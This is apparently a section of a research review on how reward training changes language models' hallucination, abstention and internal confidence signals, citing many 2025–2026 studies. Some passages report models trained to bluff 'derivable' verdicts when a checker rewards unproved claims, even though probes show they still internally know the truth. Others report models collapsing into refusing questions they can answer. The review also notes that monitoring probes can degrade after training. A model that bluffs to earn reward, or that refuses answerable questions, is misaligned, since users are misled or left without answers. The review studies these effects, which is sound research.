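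### Hallucination rates of deployed models

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Willison (2025), a blog post, reproduces the figures in the first two columns:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The card doesn't define the hallucination rate precisely. If it is the share of all questions answered wrongly, the questions not counted as right or wrong went unanswered. On that reading, o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than o1 because it abstained much less. The search agent changed in a similar way. But OpenAI (2025) says all the o-series models were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so comparing o3 with o1 can't show the effect of adding it.

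The same trade-off appears in 2026 models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online version of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, explains that this kind of score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. On 100 hard questions, Mythos Preview was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong and a net score of 33.1.

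Rankings depend on the measure. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but ranked 15th for avoiding hallucinations. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model gets wrong or declines to answer. Mythos Preview's results above would give a rate of 27.0/39.9, or 68%. A less accurate model that got 30% right and 35% wrong and abstained on 35% would have a rate of 50%, despite giving more wrong answers overall.

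These figures don't isolate the effect of reward training. Successive models differ in their base training, size and data, and developers rarely publish results from just before the reward stage. The models' later training may also include preference data that favors confident wording, or examples that teach the model to abstain. Any of these could account for a change in the hallucination rate.

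### Rewards for abstaining

The obvious remedy is to score wrong answers below "I don't know". Gao and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under the rule given earlier, a model should then answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. In practice, models often began abstaining on most questions early in training. With a batch of 64 questions, the Llama model soon abstained on all of them, and learning stopped because every attempt in a group received the same reward.

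On a hard question, a group of attempts often contains only wrong answers and abstentions. GRPO then reinforces the abstentions because they score above the group's average. Early in training, such groups outnumber those that contain both a right answer and an abstention, so the model falls into the "abstention trap", learning to abstain before it learns which questions it can answer.

KARL rewards abstention only if no attempt in the group is right. If at least one is right, "I don't know" scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. During the first stage of training, half the questions use a plain correctness reward, so that groups with no right answer don't push the model towards silence. The second stage uses the KARL reward throughout. On NaturalQuestions, the two methods gave these results:

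| Starting model | Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1, 0 or −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

Gao and colleagues emphasize that KARL keeps accuracy slightly above the untrained models'. Compared with the correctness reward, though, KARL lowered Llama's accuracy by 13.6 points and its rate of wrong answers by 27.0 points, removing about two wrong answers for each right one lost. For Qwen, it removed between three and four. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

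When the first stage rewarded only correctness, the Llama model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't bring abstention back. The model never sampled "I don't know", so the new reward had no abstentions to reinforce. Reinforcement learning may therefore fail to restore abstention even in a model that still has an internal signal of what it knows.

KARL also sets a low bar for counting a question as known, since one correct answer in 16 attempts is enough. A model that gets a question right 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and KARL would then penalize it for abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong.

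Liu and colleagues use a similar rule for search agents. Their method, BAPO, adds a 0.5 bonus for "I don't know" when no attempt succeeds, but mostly withholds it until accuracy stops improving. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 44.8% accuracy and abstained on 16.8% of questions. With a fixed bonus for every "I don't know", accuracy was 30.6% and abstention was 53.1%, because abstaining was an easy way to earn reward. BAPO's abstentions seem reasonably well chosen, since a model trained only for correctness failed on about three quarters of the questions that BAPO's models declined.

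*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also rewards the model for judging whether its reasoning supports its answer. Its Qwen2.5-7B model attempted 83.5% of a set of harder mathematics problems and got 50.9% of the whole set right. A version trained to make the judgment but not to abstain got 51.2% right, so the option to abstain barely lowered accuracy. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for correctly naming the missing information. The second requirement makes it harder to earn the full reward by always answering "I don't know". The resulting 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as some much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1.

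### When a model abstains on questions it can answer

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows that penalizing wrong answers can abruptly change how often a model abstains. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 70.1% of its answers right on a sample of GSM8K problems. At that accuracy, always answering breaks even if each wrong answer loses 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34, times as many points as a right answer earns. After 100 steps of GRPO with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of test problems. With 1.25 times the penalty, it answered 94%. With four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the model has at least about a 90% chance of being right, which it surely had on some of those problems.

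Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model answers with probability σ(v), where v is an adjustable score and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The push from the reward and the pull of the KL penalty towards the starting model are both multiplied by

σ(v) × (1 − σ(v))

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time. Once the model almost always abstains, both forces are about 30 times weaker, and the KL penalty can't bring it back to answering. The model also abstains more on easy questions, because its tendency to answer is partly shared across questions and losses on hard ones lower it for all of them.

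They tested this on a mix of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median for easy questions stayed at 1.000.

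Che and colleagues show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which these runs didn't use, can cause a further problem. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts abstain and one answers, with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer. GRPO gives the answer an advantage of about +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. The model then gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident, although with this penalty it should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

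Some models avoid this collapse or recover from it. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly but recovered on most easy questions after more than 6,000 steps. Che and colleagues also cite methods that reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal by using a penalty of 1. Those methods probably used training questions where answering everything didn't lose points. In Che and colleagues' own experiments, the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so a model that can reason first may behave differently.

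## Whether the internal signal survives the training

When Che and colleagues forced their collapsed models to answer easy questions, the models were still nearly always right. The knowledge had survived, but the models might have lost the ability to tell which questions they knew the answers to. To find out, researchers have to compare a model's activations before and after training, and few have done so.

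### How a probe can fail

A frozen probe tests whether the old way of reading a signal still works on the trained model. A refit probe tests whether a simple classifier can find the signal at all. Take a probe that, before training, gives an average score of +2 to questions the model can answer and −2 to questions it can't. Scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe predicts "can answer" for any score above 0. If the scores follow bell curves and the two groups are equally large, training could have these effects:

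| Effect of training | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC | Refit probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Raises every score by 4 | 51% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Turns the line between the two groups by 63 degrees | 82% | 0.90 | 0.998 |
| Moves the groups together, to +0.5 and −0.5 | 69% | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Raising every score lowers the frozen probe's accuracy more than the other changes do, but moving the cutoff from 0 to 4 restores it completely. This is a shifted criterion, because raising all the scores past a fixed cutoff has the same effect as lowering the cutoff. Turning the line between the groups leaves the information in place, but only a refit probe recovers all of it. The model loses information only when the groups move closer together, and then both the frozen and refit probes do worse.

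The 63-degree turn matches one measured in real models. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version of it trained by GRPO on grade-school mathematics. Nabi fitted a separate probe to each layer of each model to distinguish 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions. The best probe in each model had an AUROC of 1.00. But the directions of the two models' probes had an average cosine of about 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees, and in one middle layer they were almost at right angles.

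Nabi's probes separated types of question, which is much easier than separating known answers from unknown ones. A classifier that saw only the words of the prompt scored 0.99. The angle may also exaggerate the change. When two groups are far apart, many directions separate them, and the directions that two methods found in the same untrained model had an average cosine of only 0.85. Researchers have to apply an old probe to a trained model to learn how well it works there.

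### A reward for unproved claims

*Honesty Is a Race* does this in its main experiment, which uses logic puzzles to stand in for a problem in checking code. Tests can prove that a program has a bug, but not that it is correct. Rewarding the verdict "correct" whenever the tests find nothing therefore reinforces bluffing about bugs that the tests miss.

Each puzzle has facts, rules and a goal. Suppose p1 and p2 are true, p3 follows from p1 and p2, and p4 follows from p3. Then p4 is derivable. If the last rule is instead that p4 follows from p6, and nothing establishes p6, then p4 is underivable. The researchers made each underivable puzzle by changing one rule of a derivable one, so the two had the same length and number of rules. The real puzzles involved 20 statements.

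The model could answer "derivable" and give a proof, or answer "underivable" and list everything that follows from the facts. A program could check either answer. The reward was 1 for a valid proof, r for "underivable" with a correct list, and 0 for an incorrect list. By design, "derivable" without a valid proof also earned a reward, b.

On an underivable puzzle, the bluff always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p, the chance that the list is correct. Honesty therefore pays better on average when

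pr/b > 1

The researchers started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had fine-tuned on the puzzles. On puzzles with proofs two levels deep, 77% of the model's lists were correct. If a bluff gets a reward of 0.6, honesty has the same expected reward when r = 0.6/0.77, or about 0.78.

GRPO turns even a small difference into steady pressure. If a bluff pays 0.6, an honest attempt pays 0.5 on average, and two of eight answers are bluffs, the group's average is 0.525. Each bluff then has an advantage of +0.075 and each honest attempt −0.025 on average. (The researchers left out the division by the standard deviation.) After 100 to 160 training steps, the model's answers to underivable puzzles were:

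| pr/b at the start | Underivable puzzles answered "underivable" |
|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.80 (four runs) | 0% |
| 0.93 (two runs) | 35% and 76% |
| 0.95 (four runs) | 68% to 85% |
| 1.07 to 3.00 (seven runs) | 94% to 100% |

The starting model answered honestly 99% of the time. Honesty survived in some runs slightly below the break-even point because practice made the model better at the task. In the runs at 0.95, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%, but the share of correct lists rose from 77% to about 86%, which made the average reward for honesty higher than for bluffing for the first time. A control used a lottery that gave any honest attempt a 77% chance of receiving r, whether or not the list was correct. The average reward was the same at the start, but improving at the task did not raise it. Honesty collapsed in every lottery run below the break-even point.

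In runs just above the break-even point, the model also became less honest for a while. It learned to avoid answering "underivable" on derivable puzzles, where that answer is wrong, and this made it avoid the answer on underivable puzzles too. The researchers measured this effect across puzzle types before training by comparing gradients, the directions in which each puzzle pushes the model's weights. An update on derivable puzzles moved the verdict on underivable ones about as much as an update on underivable puzzles did (a ratio of 1.03). Early training would therefore mostly shift a general preference for one verdict, as a change of criterion would.

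The preference can also move the other way. In a version of the experiment with real code, a very large reward for finding bugs reduced the share of correct programs that two models judged correct, from 80% to 45% for one and from 74% to 52% for the other.

### Ten collapsed models

Ten of the models trained on the two-level puzzles ended up bluffing almost every time, four under the checker and six under the lottery. Before training, the researchers had fitted a probe to the starting model's activations at the last token of the prompt, and it distinguished derivable puzzles from underivable ones with 99% accuracy. They then applied the same probe, without refitting it, to the ten bluffing models.

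The original probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, but with its original cutoff of zero, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. Underivable puzzles had average scores between −18 and −9 in models that stayed honest. In the collapsed models, they averaged between +2 and +13, while derivable puzzles averaged between +22 and +27. Because the underivable puzzles still scored well below the derivable ones, a higher cutoff would separate most of them again. Refit probes made only three to six errors on 240 puzzles.

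This is close to a pure shift of criterion, as when people answer more freely because mistakes are penalized less. The models still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle internally but had stopped acting on the distinction. The old direction became slightly less useful when the pressure to bluff was stronger. Under the checker, the frozen probe's AUROC was about 0.97 at a ratio of 0.80 and 0.92 at 0.40. Two layers earlier, though, a frozen probe scored at least 0.99 in all ten models.

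Because the starting model was almost always right, its probe could have been detecting either the truth or the answer the model was about to give. The collapsed models gave the same answer to nearly every puzzle, so differences in their answers can't explain the remaining gap. But they may have leaned towards "derivable" more strongly on some puzzles than on others. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which a model always scores option A at 0, and scores option B at −1 when B is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model always chooses A, but B's score still shows whether B is right. A collapsed model's output probabilities may likewise retain a distinction that is missing from its answers.

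An ordinary correctness reward wouldn't reward false claims, so the collapse is weak evidence of how often RLVR has this effect. The runs closest to ordinary RLVR gave a reward of 1 for either verdict with a valid proof or list, and 0 otherwise. After 100 steps on the two-level puzzles, the model was honest 99% of the time, and the frozen probe was 99.6% accurate with its original cutoff. On three-level puzzles, the probe's accuracy was about 90% before training and 89.6% after. In this setting, a reward for checked answers damaged neither the signal nor the criterion. It also gave the model no reason to bluff, unlike a reward for factual answers that gives nothing for "I don't know".

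The puzzles test whether a model can work out the truth from a prompt that contains everything it needs. Whether a model can tell if it remembers someone's birthday depends on information in its weights, and training might affect that ability differently. The probe results also come from one small model and one position in the prompt.

### Probes at successive checkpoints

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested an internal signal for mistakes in reasoning at 13 checkpoints from the RLVR stage of OLMo 2 1B, a billion-parameter model. They took a correct solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, planted an error in an early step, for example by adding 3 to a number, and had the model write the rest. At each checkpoint, they then fitted a probe to tell corrupted solutions from clean ones, using activations at a later number that depended on the altered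 step.

When the planted error was an added 3, the AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range smaller than the margin of error on a single checkpoint. Two other kinds of planted error gave similarly narrow ranges. To check that the method could detect changes, Bangera and Gupta also fitted probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These worked well at the final answer (AUROC 0.93) but were close to chance during the reasoning.

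The results make a large loss of this signal unlikely, but the training had only a small effect, raising first-attempt accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3%. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps, so any earlier change would have been missed. In a follow-up analysis, giving the probes more solutions raised the average AUROC at the same layer to 0.933, which suggests that the amount of data mattered more than the stage of training.

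Bangera and Gupta suggest that probes fitted to a base model should keep working throughout RLVR, but they didn't test this, because they fitted new probes at every checkpoint. Noticing an arithmetic mistake is also different from knowing whether one remembers a fact.

Ravulapalli and Chadha studied how well models keep track of information in a prompt. Their prompts assign a task to each of several names, add distracting text, and end with a question about one name's task. With ten names, the share of correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of GRPO training on code. A probe for the correct task showed no trend. The model's answers therefore got worse without a detectable loss of the internal information.

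That is weak evidence that the information stayed constant. The run had only five usable checkpoints, so a standard rank-correlation test detects a decline only if the probe gets worse from each checkpoint to the next. The fall in the model's own accuracy is also uncertain, because with 300 trials per checkpoint it is only about twice its standard error, assuming the trials were independent.

A second analysis in the same paper, also of training with a coding reward, did find a decline:

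| Probe | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.4% | 71.4% | 15.0 points |
| Refit | 86.4% | 79.2% | 7.2 points |

Refitting the probe recovered about half of the decline. The rest could be information that was lost, or that moved to another layer or into a form a linear probe can't read. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against dividing the decline into "rotation" and "loss" based on this evidence. Anyone using a probe to monitor a model should test the probe again after training.

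They also compared public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its errors from 194 to 58 in 400 trials and raised the probe's accuracy from 79% to 95%. Preference training and RLVR then changed both very little. As with abstention and the variety of answers, the largest change came before RLVR, but here it was an improvement.

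### Signs that the signal can weaken

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tracked how well probes predicted problem difficulty while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned mathematics with a variant of GRPO. Probes trained on human difficulty ratings of competition problems stayed level or improved. Probes trained on model-derived difficulty scores for grade-school problems got worse across most layers. Checkpoints tended to be more accurate when the probes for human-rated difficulty were better, and less accurate when the probes for model-derived difficulty were better.

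The paper interprets the decline as GRPO overwriting a noisy signal. If so, the model lost information about which problems are hard for models, which is close to a knowledge boundary. But the difficulty scores stayed the same while the model learned to solve more of the problems. If its activations tracked its changing ability, a probe for the old scores would get worse even if the model lost no information about what it could solve. The two sets of scores also covered different problems, so differences between the problems could partly explain the contrast.

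Damani and colleagues found the weakest internal signal of all these experiments. The linear probe that scored close to chance on HotpotQA used the final layer of their correctness-trained model, and its AUROC averaged only 0.53 on six other sets of questions. These are roughly the scores we would expect if reward training had destroyed the model's information about its own accuracy.

However, a near-chance probe is weak evidence that training removed a signal. Damani and colleagues report no such probe on the starting model, so the signal may have been just as weak before training. The final layer is also a poor place to probe, since probes in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* worked best around the middle of the network or a little later. And this probe clearly missed information about correctness, because the same model's answer probabilities predicted correctness much better on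 HotpotQA. A model calculates those probabilities from its final-layer activations, so the activations at the answer tokens must contain at least that much information about correctness.

### What supervised training does to the signal

Supervised fine-tuning can also make models stop admitting ignorance. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA. The fine-tuned model refused far fewer of the questions it should have refused. Yet probes fitted to the original model to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones still had high AUROCs when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model. The signal had kept both its information and its direction, unlike the one Nabi studied.

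Shi and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned model extra training on when to refuse, and its honesty score recovered sharply within 60 training steps. They argue that such a quick recovery means the model had never lost its awareness of what it didn't know. This is less convincing because a model can score fairly well on their measure of honesty without recognizing which questions are unanswerable. The measure is an F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything scores 67%.

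On questions about nonexistent concepts, the extra training raised the F1 score from 35% to 68%. But the model refused more answerable questions as well as more unanswerable ones, and the gap between the two refusal rates narrowed from 14 to 9 points. The gap widened on only two of the five test sets. The quick recovery may therefore be mostly another change in how readily the model refuses, this time towards caution. The frozen probes are better evidence that the signal survived, but they detected questions with false premises, which a model can sometimes recognize without knowing which facts it remembers.

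#### Learning facts without updating the judgment

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested remembered facts more directly. They asked models "Can you answer this question correctly?" and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Seven models then learned new facts through supervised fine-tuning. All seven became more accurate, but in six of them the score became worse at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

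A judgment can get worse in this way simply because it is out of date. Suppose training teaches a model some answers chosen at random from those it used to get wrong, and leaves all its yes-or-no scores unchanged. The newly learned questions then have the same range of scores as the questions it still gets wrong, so comparing the two groups gives an AUROC of 0.5. The overall AUROC becomes

(old accuracy × old AUROC + gain in accuracy × 0.5) / new accuracy

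The last column of this table applies the formula to the results of Fu and colleagues:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC if only outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.517 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.525 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.740 |
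| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.801 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.667 |

An outdated judgment could explain about two thirds of the fall in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, but only a quarter of the large fall in the 3-billion one. It could explain more if the models also forgot some answers, since the formula counts only the net gain. Forgetting happens with this kind of training. In a separate experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 5,000 trained questions rose from 68% to 87%, while accuracy on other questions fell from 67% to 55%. The two smallest models had almost no useful judgment before training.

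Afterwards, training the models to judge their own answers raised the AUROC above its original level in all seven models. This doesn't prove that the original signal survived, because the same training without any new facts helped about as much. The training may have taught the models to judge their answers better than they ever had.

A test with successive updates more clearly supports the idea that the signal becomes outdated. Fu and colleagues added a small set of weights to the 7-billion-parameter model and trained them only to judge whether it could answer. They then taught the model two more batches of facts. When they kept the judgment weights frozen, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.776 and then 0.754. When they retrained those weights after each batch, it stayed at about 0.80. The model still had the information needed for a good judgment, but it had to relearn how to use it. Correctness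 rewards can produce the same mismatch whenever they change which questions a model gets right, as they did in the *KARL* experiments.

### Confidence and backtracking

The internal signal plausibly won't decay from lack of use. A reasoning model has to choose whether to accept an answer or go back and check it. If it uses internal confidence to choose, and checking leads to more correct answers, then rewarding correct answers should help preserve the signal.

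Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found evidence for the first part of the argument. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: Olmo 3, Qwen3 and R1-Distill. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations at low ratings from those at high ratings to get a confidence direction.

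Pushing the models' activations along this direction toward higher confidence lowered the chance that the next word would signal backtracking, such as "Wait" or "But", by 22 to 34 percentage points. Pushing toward lower confidence raised it by 36 to 42 points. When the researchers kept pushing after the model proposed an answer, higher confidence shortened the reasoning by about 1,300 tokens on average, and lower confidence lengthened it by about 2,500.

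Cheng and colleagues also found a direction that separated final answers from earlier proposals. Intervening on it changed backtracking about as much as intervening on the confidence direction did, but hardly affected the confidence the models stated. This makes it less likely that the confidence direction simply represents a readiness to stop.

The second part of the argument is weaker, because much of the backtracking seems to achieve nothing. In about 87% of responses, the model proposed only one distinct answer, though it made about eight proposals on average. Changing how often the models backtracked had little effect on accuracy. If checking rarely changes the answer, rewarding correctness creates little pressure to preserve the signal that controls checking. The signal may matter more on hard problems, where models change their answers more often.

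In ordinary reasoning, stated confidence was also only loosely related to whether the model stopped. The rank correlation was 0.15, out of a possible maximum of about 0.59 because final answers were much rarer than other proposals. The researchers built the direction from stated confidence, so it needn't track correctness. R1-Distill, which learned to reason only by imitation, responded to steering much as the other models did, so a model can have this mechanism without reward training of its own. None of the three comparisons included the same model before its reward stage. Even if training preserves the confidence that controls when a model stops, the model could still lose the ability to tell at the start whether it knows enough to answer a question.

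### The missing experiment

No study appears to have tracked a probe for remembered facts through a single training run that rewarded only correct answers. The closest studies examine logical truth, planted arithmetic errors, information in the prompt or the difficulty of mathematics problems.

A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers would ask a model thousands of factual questions many times each, fit a probe that predicts which ones it can answer, and then train the model with a plain correctness reward. At every checkpoint they would ask the questions again, because the model's knowledge would have changed, and test both the frozen probe and a new one. The runs in *KARL* that ended with no abstentions would be a good place to start.

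If the frozen probe still predicted what the original model knew, but not what the trained model knew, the signal would be out of date. Researchers would have good evidence that training had eroded the signal only if probes refit on the trained model also failed, across several layers and with more flexible classifiers, on questions the model still sometimes got right.

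## Training that restores reported confidence

If a model states 95% confidence in everything after reward training, researchers can train it to report its chances of being right. How easily useful confidence returns is indirect evidence of whether the model still has an internal signal of what it knows. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes poor stated confidence as a "readout failure", in which the signal exists but what the model says doesn't reflect it. Similarly, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) proposes that calibration training sharpens a weak signal the model already has.

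But the training could also build a new signal. For instance, Fu and colleagues' models ended up better at judging their own answers than they were originally.

### Telling a recovered signal from a new one

If training on a few labeled examples restores a model's reported confidence, that suggests its internal signal of what it knows survived reinforcement learning, because a thousand graded answers can't teach a model which of millions of facts it remembers. Recovery that transfers to a new subject is stronger evidence, since graded mathematics problems contain no information about which trivia a model knows. The training also has to raise AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, because a model can lower its ECE by stating its average accuracy every time.

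The test also depends on when the training happens. Many studies train a model for confidence and correctness together, which can prevent a problem with reported confidence but doesn't repair a model that already has one.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested how few labels a model needs to learn to report its confidence accurately. The researchers added a small set of weights to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained them to produce a confidence score before the model answered. In the first stage, the target was the agreement among 20 sampled answers to each of about 560,000 questions, which needed no known answers. In the second stage, the target was the model's actual accuracy on 1,000 questions with known answers.

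| Training for the confidence score | AUROC, five sets used in training | AUROC, five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| 1,000 labeled questions only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Agreement, then 1,000 labeled questions | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| About 560,000 labeled questions | 0.862 | 0.858 |

The two-stage method reached about 98% of full labeling's AUROC. This is good evidence that the model already had most of the necessary information, although some of the gain may come from learning which types of question it finds hard. On ParaRel, whose questions come from templates, the 1,000 labels raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.84. Ni and colleagues used ordinary instruction-trained models, so their result can't show whether a model keeps this information after reinforcement learning on correct answers.

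Experiments by Yax and colleagues suggest that the part of confidence training likely to transfer to new subjects is learning to follow the consistency of one's own answers. Their models learned this earlier in training than they learned to follow accuracy, and it carried over to new subjects. If correctness rewards make wrong answers more consistent, consistency becomes a weaker cue to whether an answer is right.

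### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with the model's long reasoning mode turned off. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence error, a version of ECE that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The description of this run doesn't specify how the researchers measured confidence, but the two error values match their main results for token probabilities. Averaged over five test sets, those results were:

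| Measure of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

The rise to 0.98, which we mentioned earlier alongside results on stated confidence, was therefore probably a rise in token probabilities. Stated confidence also seems to have risen, from an average of roughly 90% before training to roughly 95% after, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy.

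The overconfidence error is hard to interpret because it exceeds ECE after training, which the published formula makes impossible. The researchers may have averaged it over only the overconfident answers. The drops in AUROC are easier to interpret and suggest that both kinds of confidence became less informative, though some of the test sets are small.

#### The gradient conflict

The paper also offers a proof that raising accuracy and improving calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to the response. The proof compares two gradients, the directions of change that would most improve accuracy and calibration. Their inner product, which is negative when they conflict, is

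−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

where ℓ is the calibration error and c is average confidence. In an overconfident model, ∂ℓ/∂c is positive because more confidence would increase the error. If right answers also tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the whole expression is negative. Making right answers more common then raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it.

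But the proof treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 90% confidence on right answers and 80% on wrong ones, for an average of 85%. If its accuracy rises to 60%, its average confidence rises only to 86%, so the gap shrinks from 35 points to 26. Allowing accuracy to change, the inner product for a squared gap becomes

2(c − a) × (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

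where a is accuracy. This is never negative for an overconfident model, because confidence lies between 0 and 1 and the covariance therefore can't exceed the variance. The proof establishes a conflict between raising accuracy and lowering average confidence, which is narrower than a conflict between accuracy and calibration.

A simpler reason to separate the two rewards is that a combined reward can reinforce wrong solutions. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, seven with 90% confidence and one with 10%. Under Damani and colleagues' combined reward (RLCR), the seven receive −0.81 each and the other receives −0.01. The low-confidence attempt is far above the average, so the update reinforces all of its tokens, including those of the wrong solution.

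#### How the separate rewards work

The paper's method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model write its solution, then a marker, then its confidence. The solution tokens get an ordinary correctness reward. The confidence tokens get a separate reward, which is higher the closer the stated number is to a target:

target = ½ × (1 if this attempt is right, otherwise 0) + ½ × (share of the group that is right)

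If two of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.625 for those two and 0.125 for the other six. The share of correct attempts in the group gives a steadier estimate of the problem's difficulty, and each attempt's own result trains the model to tell its good solutions from its bad ones.

The reward uses the absolute difference from the target, which introduces a bias. A model that couldn't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would do best by always stating 12.5%, the median of the eight targets, even though it is right 25% of the time. The paper's proof that the method leads to accurate confidence assumes a scoring rule without this bias.

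DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, about the same as GRPO. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the starting model's stated confidence and 0.372 after GRPO. On MATH500, its AUROC was 0.861, compared with 0.566 for the starting model and 0.475 after GRPO, so DCPO did much more than lower every confidence score. Without the separation, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258.

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict correctness from the GRPO model's token probabilities. It averaged an AUROC of only 0.575, which they interpret as a sign that GRPO had distorted the model's internal representation. But the classifier did not use the model's activations. A simple score from the same model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.749, so the classifier missed information in its inputs.

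### When models rarely state low confidence

A reward can reinforce low confidence only if the model sometimes states it. Wang and colleagues, whose starting models rarely stated a confidence below 0.5, prove that this slows learning. For each possible confidence value, the gradient is

probability of stating the value × (its average reward − overall average reward)

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right, but it states 95% confidence in 98% of its attempts and 20% in the other 2%. Under a Brier penalty, stating the accurate 20% scores −0.16 on average, while stating 95% scores −0.72. Yet the gradient towards stating 20% is only 0.011, compared with 0.141 if the model stated each value half the time.

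The model can still reduce its ECE by shifting among the few confidence values it already uses, for example by favoring 85% over 95% on every question. That brings average confidence closer to accuracy but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* describes a similar collapse, in which right and wrong answers share a handful of values. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that rescaling the numbers afterwards can't fix this.

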